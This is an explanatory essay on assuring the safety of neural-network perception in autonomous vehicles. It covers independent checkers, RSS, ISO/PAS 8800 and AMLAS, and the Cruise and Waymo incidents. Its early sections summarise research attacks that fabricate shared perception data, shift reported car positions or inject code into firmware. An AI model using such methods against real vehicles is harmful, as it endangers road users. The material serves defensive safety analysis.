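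In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) used such false data to add objects to another vehicle's perception or remove them. Their attacks succeeded in more than 86% of simulated cases. They equipped three real vehicles with lidar and Baidu's Apollo driving software, and report that the attacks ran in real time and triggered hazards such as hard braking and collisions. Only 8 of the study's 211 scenarios came from the real-vehicle test site.

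An invented car directly ahead is easy to question if the receiving vehicle's own sensors show an empty road. The attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) therefore altered the reported positions of real cars instead. It shifted a car's position by no more than half a metre per frame over three frames, too little for most existing checks to detect. The tracking software accumulated these shifts into an error of about 1.4 metres, as if the car were drifting sideways. The prediction software then projected the drift forward, typically putting the predicted path off by 3 to 5 metres, so a car staying in its lane could appear to be cutting in.

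A case counted as dangerous if the predicted path came within 3 metres of the receiving vehicle, close enough to trigger emergency braking in some driving software. This happened in 19% to 50% of cases with simulated traffic, depending on the models and the attacker's knowledge, and in 7% to 11% of cases with data recorded from real vehicles. The paper's headline figure of "up to 50%" comes from the simulated data.

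These cases replayed existing journeys, so the receiving vehicle could not react. In a further simulation, the vehicle could react, and the attack made it brake needlessly in 9 of 12 cases. In another 10 cases, the attacker made an approaching car appear to move away, which raised the collision risk in four of them. The 2026 experiments produced wrong tracks and manoeuvres, but they did not attack a real vehicle.

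The attacker needs a copy of the perception model, but vehicles that share feature maps typically use the same model, so anyone who controls one of them has a copy. When the two vehicles used different networks linked by a translation layer, the attack on single frames still succeeded in 87.5% of cases.

### Intrusion through the vehicle's network

An attacker who can run code inside the vehicle could send commands to the brakes, as the Jeep hackers did, or replace sensor data before it reaches the perception software. Neither attack requires deceiving a sensor. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that injected code into firmware and changed sensor data in real time. It caused emergency braking or collisions with Apollo 7.0, including when the software combined camera and lidar data. Replaying a recorded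 scene could also cause an accident.

The perception network may work perfectly in such a case and give a reasonable description of a scene that no longer exists, so training it to resist adversarial stickers would not help.

### Do laboratory attacks overstate the risk?

Curran and colleagues, who work in vehicle security themselves, criticise much of this research. Some studies count any misclassification as a success, while others only try to evade a popular defence, so their results are hard to compare. Few show that an attack would make the vehicle do anything dangerous, and fewer still show in how many situations it would. Tracking, sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors) and maps may correct a wrong label before it affects the driving.

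Tracking helps most when an error is brief. According to Wang and colleagues, trackers typically keep an object's track for up to about three seconds after the object was last detected. A car at 60 km/h takes the same three seconds to travel from 70 to 20 metres from a pedestrian, the range over which the lidar attack on the sensor without fingerprinting almost always succeeded. If the lidar never detects the pedestrian, its tracker has no track to keep. The shared-perception attack even uses tracking to turn small errors into a larger one.

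A stronger objection to the lidar results is that the Autoware vehicle that hit the mock car detected obstacles from lidar data, so the crash is weak evidence about cars that use sensor fusion, which also checks cameras and radar. Sato and colleagues agree that fusion generally improves robustness, but they consider it far from sufficient because those sensors have their own weaknesses. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that places false lidar points where they match the camera image. Its developers tested it on five fusion models.

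A map can make a hidden stop sign harmless if the sign is permanent and the map is current. The car-park tests could not measure this benefit because the researchers had put up the signs themselves. A map can't give the same protection to pedestrians because it doesn't show where they are standing.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that attackers adapt. Fingerprinting had largely stopped the simple lidar attack until researchers used the scan timing to get around it. Designers adapt too. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that chooses random parameters for every laser shot, so that even an attacker who knows the design can't predict them. Success rates against today's cars, whether low or high, are therefore weak evidence about attacks in five years' time.

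Attackers can also reuse a method on other cars. The car that missed the altered stop sign in every run presumably has the same software as thousands of others, so the sign would probably fool them too. But attackers would have to alter each sign or aim a laser at each lidar, which limits how many cars they could endanger at once. False data in shared perception can affect only the vehicles that receive them. A remote intrusion could endanger a whole fleet at once if all its vehicles share the weakness, as they did in the Jeep case.

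## The case for surrounding the model with independent checks

Perception networks are opaque, and nobody can yet prove that one will recognise every pedestrian. Engineers can still try to limit the harm from a network's mistakes by surrounding it with simpler parts that stop the car from acting on dangerous ones. These parts can have a complete specification and a short list of failure modes, so the methods that work for brakes also work for them. On this view, Uber's engineers needed a car that would brake for a woman with a bicycle even if the network mislabelled her.

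Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* that designers cannot analyse every situation in advance, so the checks have to run while the car is driving. In principle, an argument based on these checks can also remain valid when the manufacturer replaces the network, because the checks stay the same.

### The doer and the checker

Engineers call the basic design "doer/checker". The doer, which may contain neural networks, proposes a path for the next few seconds. The checker tests the path against fixed rules, such as that the car must always be able to stop before the nearest obstacle. If the path passes, it goes to the steering and brakes. Otherwise, the checker blocks it and starts a fallback, usually a controlled stop. A dangerous path reaches the steering and brakes only if the doer proposes it and the checker wrongly accepts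 it.

The checker can be simple because checking a path is easier than finding one. A planner may have to compare thousands of paths through heavy traffic, while the checker only has to calculate whether the chosen path leaves enough room.

The pattern's advocates include Philip Koopman, who said that machine learning "breaks the Vee". *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites two related designs. Simplex, which dates from the 1990s, switches from a complex controller to a simple, trusted one when the complex one nears a safety limit. In Certified Control, the doer must submit evidence with each proposal for the checker to examine, such as lidar points showing that the lane ahead is clear.

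A strict checker also makes mistakes. If it tests ten paths a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. Uber delayed its emergency braking in Tempe because it feared false alarms, so a checker that brakes too often may be switched off.

### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 lets developers split a safety requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a lower level, which is called ASIL decomposition. If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the two new levels must add up to the original one. An ASIL D requirement can be split into C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM.

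The last option suits a doer/checker design especially well, because the checker takes the whole ASIL D requirement and the learned doer needs no ASIL. The B plus B option suits two perception channels, each built to the ASIL B that Andreasyan and colleagues describe for perception in some vehicles.

The addition is a convention and does not calculate a probability. Decomposition also leaves the hardware target unchanged, so the two elements together must still stay within the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D. Above all, the elements must be sufficiently independent. Developers have to look for cascading failures, in which one element disables the other, and common-cause failures, in which a single event disables both, like the cracked master cylinder in the dual-circuit brake.

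### The following distance in RSS

The best-known set of rules for a checker comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
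- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

RSS is designed to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

The first rule requires a minimum distance to the car in front. RSS assumes that the lead car brakes as hard as can reasonably be expected. The following car keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. The minimum distance is

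d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the following and lead cars, ρ is the response time, a is the following car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is its minimum braking and B is the lead car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s². The following car brakes at 4 m/s² and the lead car at 8 m/s².

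| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Following car during the response, at its initial speed: 20 × 0.5 | 10 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating: ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Following car braking from 21 m/s: 21² / 8 | 55.1 m |
| Lead car braking to a stop: 20² / 16 | −25 m |
| Minimum distance | 40.4 m |

If the gap falls below this minimum, the following car may use its response time but must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front if the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the RSS model rules out such collisions. The method also extends the proof to executable code. A pedestrian detector cannot be proved safe in this way because it has no complete specification.

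The proof depends on the chosen values. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the following car needs 45.4 metres, and one that kept only 40.4 may hit the lead car. Assuming that the lead car might stop instantly would raise the minimum to 65.4 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values because the values determine the trade-off between safety and normal traffic flow.

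### If the lead car is never perceived

The formula takes the lead car's position and speed from perception. Suppose the lead car is 40.4 metres ahead, but perception misses it and reports the next vehicle, 150 metres away. The checker calculates that the gap is ample and approves the doer's plan to continue at 20 m/s. The lead car then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25 metres. The following car hits it at 20 m/s (72 km/h), about 3.3 seconds after the braking began.

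The theorem is still true, since it concerns a car whose position is known. Late detection also reduces the protection, because it lengthens the response time. If perception takes an extra second to detect the braking, the minimum distance in the example rises from 40.4 to 73.4 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this dependence and proposed that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object. They aim for no more than one fatality in 10⁹ hours and claim that about 10⁵ hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing. The data requirement is presumably this low because the subsystems' error probabilities are multiplied. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 32,000, and the errors are independent, both will make one in the same hour about once every billion hours.

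### How independent are two channels?

One channel might use cameras, and the other radar and lidar. Cameras capture colours and signs but work poorly in glare, which has little effect on radar. Radar measures speed directly but gives a coarser picture. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, both channels must miss the obstacle for the car to fail to brake.

Suppose that each channel misses 1 object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object once in a million encounters:

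0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes the other channel miss too. These shared misses occur in 0.05 × 0.001 of encounters, or 1 in 20,000. The remaining misses coincide by chance less than once in a million encounters, so they add little to the total.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss the object |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
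| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

A third channel would barely improve the 5% case if the common cause affected it too. Thick fog, for example, can degrade both cameras and lidar. Two networks may have been trained on data in which the same team forgot to label people lying in the road. Both channels may also rely on the same clock, power supply or map.

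Testers can measure the share of misses that have a common cause if that share is large. In a million encounters, they would expect about 50 joint misses if the share were 5%, compared with one if the misses were independent. A share of 0.1% would add about one more, too few to distinguish from chance. Testers also need people or another sensor to establish what was really there. The test drives must include the common cause, or the share will appear to be zero.

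The 5% share describes how often ordinary conditions defeat both channels, but attackers can look for a method that does so every time. Gupta and Passerone describe one such attempt, which uses false lidar points that match the camera image. Someone who can already run code on the vehicle's computers may be able to change both data streams before either channel processes them. During such an attack, both channels may miss the object almost every time. Even if such attacks affected only one encounter in 100,000, they would add ten joint misses per million encounters to the one expected from independent errors.

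Diversity still makes an attack harder. A laser aimed at the lidar leaves the camera working, so the attacker needs a second method to defeat the camera at the same place and time. Running the checker on a separate computer can force an intruder to break into two systems, if the two do not share a weakness.

A car that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle will also brake when only one reports a false obstacle. Requiring both to agree would prevent this but would let an attacker hide an object by deceiving one. With three channels, the designer can require two to agree, which gives some protection against both false and hidden obstacles.

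### The fallback stop

A checker that blocks a path must supply an alternative. For a vehicle with no driver, this is usually a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, often a stop, that an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot continue. Despite the name, the definition does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. A car stopped just beyond a bend or in front of a fire station can still be in danger or endanger others.

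Shinde and colleagues propose measuring the difference between the fallback a vehicle was designed to perform and the one it can achieve in a particular scene. A plan to stop on the hard shoulder is of little use if other vehicles are blocking the shoulder. They want developers to record how quickly the vehicle detects the problem, when it starts the manoeuvre and where it comes to rest, and to report success rates separately for each type of fault and driving condition. Two events in San Francisco show how large the difference can be.

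#### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and she ended up in the path of an unoccupied Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what followed from reports that Cruise commissioned.

The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute but lost her two seconds before it hit her, and then recognised her only intermittently. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead. This arguably gives partial support to independent checks, since the braking did not require the correct label. But the car issued the brake command only 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at about 30 km/h. Braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided the collision.

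The car ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Its collision detection had wrongly identified a side impact, so about 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped again because it detected a slipping wheel, still without recognising that someone was trapped. Otherwise it might have continued up to 30 metres. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

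The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this was a functional insufficiency. The fallback also depended on the car's perception of what had just happened, which was wrong. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should stay still until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. A simple checker could enforce the wait, but it would still need a reliable signal that a collision had occurred.

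Cruise emphasised the Nissan driver's role, and its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". The company did not volunteer information about the dragging to state regulators, who suspended its permits on 24 October. In November it recalled 950 vehicles for a software update. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was after this collision. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the loss of the permit eventually led Cruise to cease operations.

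#### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a surge of these requests, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

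Waymo's filing with the state lists 1,593 stoppages, as a city supervisor disclosed at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco. Some cars must have stopped more than once, because Waymo told the newspaper that just over 800 entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., though some accounts treat 1,593 as the number of cars. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire.

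These cars had mostly recognised the dark signals, but the human check that Waymo had added around the automated system ran out of capacity. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but at 100 a minute the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes, a new request waits almost nine minutes. The rates are invented, but they show how a system that works well in small outages can fail in a large one.

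The power cut was a common cause for the whole fleet. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. This could have been a second common cause, since the cars need a connection to request help, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

Waymo apologised at the hearing in March 2026. It had updated its cars to account for regional outages and cross dark intersections more decisively, changed its emergency procedures, and improved staffing for major incidents, though its representatives would not say how many people it had added. On 4 July 2026, robotaxis again stalled in traffic lanes, this time among crowds at a fireworks display. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some removals took three to four hours. The July event is a poor test of the December fix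 because crowds are a different problem from dark signals. The mayor asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes and to prove in tests that their fleets can handle large events. UN working papers from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, include a proposal for recovery plans after fleet-level failures.

The two events seem to call for opposite fallbacks. The Cruise car should have waited for remote staff, but the Waymo cars blocked streets by waiting for them. Koopman suspects that earlier complaints about stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly. A designer could require the car to stay still after any contact and clear the lane otherwise. Contact sensors might distinguish these cases without a neural network, but when confidence in the car's perception is low, the car must still use its remaining perception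 to reach the kerb.

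## The case for assuring the model itself

In the RSS example, a checker with a proven rule approved a plan that ended in a 72 km/h collision, because perception had missed the car in front. Engineers who want the safety argument to rest on the model start from cases like this. The safety argument for the checker includes a claim such as "perception detects cars ahead often enough", and that claim needs evidence. A second sensing channel does not remove this need, because it usually contains a neural network too.

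Skoglund and colleagues studied a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. A simple monitor measures voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery overheats. They point out that the monitor relieves the network of safety requirements only if it can intervene for every way the network may fail. A thermometer can detect a hot battery whatever the network estimates, but no instrument that simple can detect a pedestrian. On this view, the perception network keeps some responsibility for safety, so its requirements, data, training and tests need their own assurance argument.

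### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

The best-known advocates of this view work at the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case, using a template that links claims to evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary software assurance is not enough because data replace much of the specification. Assurance must therefore cover steps that ordinary software development does not have, such as collecting the data and choosing the model.

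The York group's method, AMLAS, allows for independent checks. It takes the model's requirements from a safety analysis of the whole system, and designers may set less demanding requirements for the model if a redundant component helps keep the system safe. The resulting safety argument includes the explicit assumption that the requirements from the system analysis are correct.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), takes a similar approach. Its introduction explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for the document to prescribe in detail how to reach an acceptably low risk. Each project must therefore build its own assurance argument. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose a design, specify and check the data, train the model, verify and validate it, analyse its remaining errors, and keep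 re-evaluating the argument while the vehicle is in use. They may have to return to an earlier step because of what they find at a later one. Hazard analysis is still done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

### The stop-sign example

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the lifecycle to a network that detects road signs. BSI, the British standards body, published this worked example in January 2025. Richard Hawkins belongs to the York group and sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO one, so the example shows how the method's supporters expect it to work and is not an independent test.

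The software first cleans up each camera image and can reject one that is too dark or noisy. It then draws a box around each object and labels it.

#### Requirements

Analysts begin by deciding how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They convert this into a probability of missing any one sign and then, using the frame rate and the behaviour of the decision software, into a requirement for single frames. The car's speed and worst-case braking determine how early it must detect the sign. They arrive at three requirements:

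- The network must correctly detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report none in more than 99% of frames. (The original wording is ambiguous, but this is the likely meaning.)
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At ten frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames produces a phantom sign every ten seconds on average. The decision software therefore has to wait until the model detects the same sign in several frames.

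Hawkins does not give the acceptable number of missed signs, and finding it may be the hardest part. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for the AI component. According to the framework, no such breakdown exists for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request.

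#### Mean average precision

Hawkins next translates the three requirements into one that developers can use in training. The network's mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs must be at least 0.90.

To calculate mAP, developers compare each box the network predicts with the correct box. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, which gives the intersection over union (IoU). Two equal boxes that overlap by half their width have an IoU of one third. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

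Precision is the share of the network's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. The network gives each detection a confidence score. If developers lower the score needed to report a sign, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, counting precision as zero at any level the network never reaches. Mean average precision is normally the mean of these averages over all classes of object.

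A further requirement extends the 0.90 to different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view.

#### Data for one release

The developers used about 52,000 images of German road signs, in 43 classes, for a vehicle intended for Britain. They set aside a fifth of each class for internal testing.

| Data requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
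| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Developers remove irrelevant German signs |
| Each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers receive training, and reviewers check random samples |
| Every UK sign has the same number of images | Developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
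| The data cover every viable combination of conditions | Developers add synthetic fog, glare and rain |

The last requirement is hard to meet. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and the other three conditions have three, which makes 1,728 combinations. The dataset averages about 1,200 images per class, so an average class could not cover every combination even if each image showed a different one. Some combinations are not viable, and synthetic images can fill gaps, but these images add only the variety their designers thought of.

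#### Training and verification

The developers start with a network from an autonomous truck, which saves time but brings in that network's history. They train many candidates on the new data, discard those that fail the requirements on the internal test data, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. They record the reasons for their decisions in a log.

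People who took no part in development then create separate verification data. They add extreme conditions, such as fog, and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in low light. They also gradually add haze to the images until the network fails. The chosen network keeps an mAP of at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, on a scale where 1 hides the sign completely.

### Can one score replace three requirements?

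An mAP of 0.90 does not guarantee detection in 95% of frames. Suppose a detector finds stop signs in 90% of the frames that contain one, never reports a false one, and cannot find the others at any confidence setting. Its average precision is exactly 0.90, so it passes, but it misses the sign in 10% of those frames, and the original requirement allows only 5%. The verification data are unusually difficult, so the same detector might reach 95% on ordinary roads, but the developers would have to show this.

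The score also fits poorly with the limit of 1.2 metres. Suppose the camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide is then about 16 pixels wide at a distance of 80 metres. Two small errors show the problem:

- If the network draws a box of 17 by 17 pixels, the IoU is still about 0.89. But software that calculates distance from the size of the box would place the sign at 75 metres, an error of almost 5 metres.
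- If the box has the right size but is 20 pixels too far to one side, it does not overlap the correct box at all, so the IoU is zero. The sideways error is only about 1 metre, which the requirement allows.

The score therefore accepts an error that the safety requirement forbids and rejects one that it permits.

Hawkins applies the limit to stop signs alone, which avoids a different problem. If the limit applied to the mean over all 43 classes, the network could pass with a score of 0.06 for stop signs and 0.92 for each of the others. The 95% requirement has the same weakness as the average in the glare example, because a detector could meet it while missing one sign in 20 in every frame.

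Hawkins writes that developers must justify the composite score's limit of 0.90, for instance by converting image positions into distances and comparing them with the 1.2 metres, but he does not do so himself. A single score is convenient for choosing among many candidate networks, but for the safety case it would be safer to test the chosen network against each of the three requirements separately.

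### German images, another camera and artificial fog

Stop signs look much the same in Germany and Britain, but they usually stand on opposite sides of the road. The dataset may also lack some British signs altogether. Removing the German signs can then meet the requirement that all signs be British, but not the requirement for equal numbers of every British sign.

The different camera matters more for stop signs. Two cameras with the same resolution can have different lenses. At 80 metres, the sign would be about 16 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, but only about 8 with a 100-degree one. The cameras may also differ in how they handle colour, noise and glare. Hawkins calls their performance "comparable", which may be true, but images of real signs from the vehicle's own camera would be much better evidence.

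The haze test has similar limits. Its method comes from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, who blend each pixel with a fixed haze colour:

new brightness = (1 − ε) × old brightness + ε × haze brightness

A haze level ε of 0.5 halves all contrast in the image. With white haze at 255, a sign with a brightness of 200 against a background of 100 becomes about 228 against 178.

Paterson and colleagues note that this assumes uniform haze, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, a sign 80 metres away loses half its contrast in fairly light fog, with visibility of about 350 metres. When visibility is 100 metres, the same sign loses about 91%, and the haze reaches 0.5 only 23 metres from the car. The test was meant to show that the network spots signs in fog as well as a competent human driver,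 but Hawkins reports no human result for comparison.

Hawkins calls the chosen network "Model 3b". *DeepCert* also has a "model 3B", which classified tiny images of speed-limit signs and did not draw bounding boxes. Hawkins does not say whether the two are the same network. If they are, the haze result is not evidence about detecting stop signs. *DeepCert* can also prove that no haze below a given level changes a network's classification, but Paterson and colleagues ran this proof only on two small networks with 30 images.

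Still, tests like this can reveal weaknesses that don't show up on clear images. In the *DeepCert* study, the network with the highest accuracy on clear images, 98.8%, became less accurate than its sister model once haze exceeded about 0.7. Both networks also assigned a completely blank image to one class of sign, which made that class seem almost immune to haze.

### What the example leaves out

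Hawkins describes the example as a single iteration that does not address every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800. The example ends with tests of the network alone and does not show how the network performs in the vehicle. He assumes other work covers hardware faults.

He also leaves out attacks. Testing with damaged and partly hidden signs may help against crude vandalism, but it does not replace testing with patterns designed to fool the network. ISO's stated scope covers insufficient AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and does not mention attacks.

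The example also stops at release, although ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on operation that includes collecting data from vehicles in use, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining and re-approving the model. A stop-sign detector could encounter a new type of roadside advertisement months after passing its tests, and the example does not show who would notice.

### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can inspect

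*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides a complete AMLAS safety case together with the software, model and data. SMIRK is a pedestrian-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images that differ too much from the training data, to prevent the car from braking for other objects.

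SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow, covering only a single-lane country road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. Even so, its safety case requires 34 documents, datasets and other items.

Borg and colleagues set separate limits for missed pedestrians, false detections, repeated misses and position errors. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model then tested it with three simulated people who were not in its training data: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

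| Measure on the verification data | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network met the limit on false detections only with the cage, but the cage also rejected real pedestrians. More than nine in ten of the additional misses were images of the construction worker. The network alone missed him in 54 of about 67,600 images, and adding the cage raised this to 2,600. The training data contained only a businessman, a man in casual clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes, so the cage probably treated the worker as an unfamiliar object. Total misses stayed within their limit, so the difference is visible only in the published breakdown by type of pedestrian.

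This result supports the case for assuring the model, because the cage is also a learned check and needed as much testing as the network it was checking. It also supports setting separate limits for false detections and missed pedestrians, since a single score might have hidden that the cage reduced false detections but increased missed pedestrians.

The safety case is also inconsistent about how often the system may miss a pedestrian at least twice in a sequence of five frames. The requirement's text allows this in 1% of sequences, but the table of results applies a limit of 3%. The measured figure with the cage was 2.3%, which meets the table's limit but not the one in the text. Outsiders can find such an inconsistency because Borg and colleagues published everything, which is rarely possible with a manufacturer's safety case.

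In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, that stood in for other objects. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data poorly represent the objects a real car might mistake for a pedestrian. They also leave attacks out of scope and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

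### Other applications of ISO/PAS 8800

Engineers have begun to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to other functions. Skoglund and colleagues used it for the network in their battery system and ISO 26262 for the monitor. They proposed testing the network by disturbing its sensor inputs, particularly to find cases where it would underestimate the charge. Abbaspour and colleagues worked through the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle for an automated-driving function and included weaknesses found in operation as one source of new safety requirements.

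*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the use of large language models in vehicles and finds the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, or making a model act in accordance with human values. The York group likewise designed AMLAS mainly for conventional networks trained before release, not for language models.

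### Unknown conditions and Assurance 2.0

Suppose a developer completes every step for the stop-sign detector, and the car then meets a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. None of the six conditions in the example covers hand-held signs. The robustness requirement, the data and the tests are all based on those conditions, so they all omit hand-held signs. This is a common-cause failure in the argument, and it means the detector can fail even when the file is complete and consistent.

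Advocates of Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed, reply that a safety case should include a search for reasons why it might be wrong. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve apply the approach to a car driven by end-to-end AI. For each claim, the team looks for such reasons, called defeaters, and must answer each one or explicitly accept the remaining risk. The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe.

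For the stop-sign detector, one defeater would be that the vehicle's camera captures distant signs with half as many pixels as the German camera. The team could answer it by testing the detector on images from the vehicle's camera. If the detector failed on these images, the team could lower the car's maximum speed so that it could stop in a shorter distance. Hand-held signs would be another defeater. The team could collect images of them, exclude roadworks from the operational design domain, or record why it accepts the risk.

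The obvious weakness is that somebody has to think of cases such as hand-held signs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to ensure that a safety case covers every relevant argument. They also list unsolved problems with measuring confidence, managing leftover doubts and avoiding confirmation bias. As a remedy, they examine each phase of development under six headings adapted from manufacturing: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. The "environment" heading might prompt somebody to mention roadworks, but no set of headings can prove that the team has thought of everything, so even "indefeasible" confidence is still a judgement based on what people currently know.

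Even so, looking for defeaters would improve the stop-sign example. The example treats the requirement for representative images as met because the two cameras are comparable. In an Assurance 2.0 case, the different camera would remain an open doubt until somebody tested the detector with the right camera.

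## The case for judging the vehicle by its driving record

Developers who forgot to account for hand-held stop signs will probably find out once their cars are on the road. Public driving tests the perception network, the planning software, the fallback stop and the remote staff together, in conditions that nobody chose. Other road users also encounter only the car's driving, and a high mAP doesn't help a pedestrian if the car fails to stop. People who reason this way want the safety argument to give the most weight to measured outcomes, such as crashes and injuries per mile.

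Driving outcomes also reflect failures that involve several components. Perception, planning and supervision all contributed to the Tempe crash, and a crash rate includes such a crash even if nobody had modelled that combination of failures.

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, a prominent supporter, wants policymakers to plan for more autonomous vehicles, but he also wants independent verification of the data and mandatory reporting of crashes and miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues, as Slotkin does, that the vehicles must be measurably better than human drivers but need not be perfect. NetChoice, an industry group, relies more heavily on the record and argues that anyone can check the published results.

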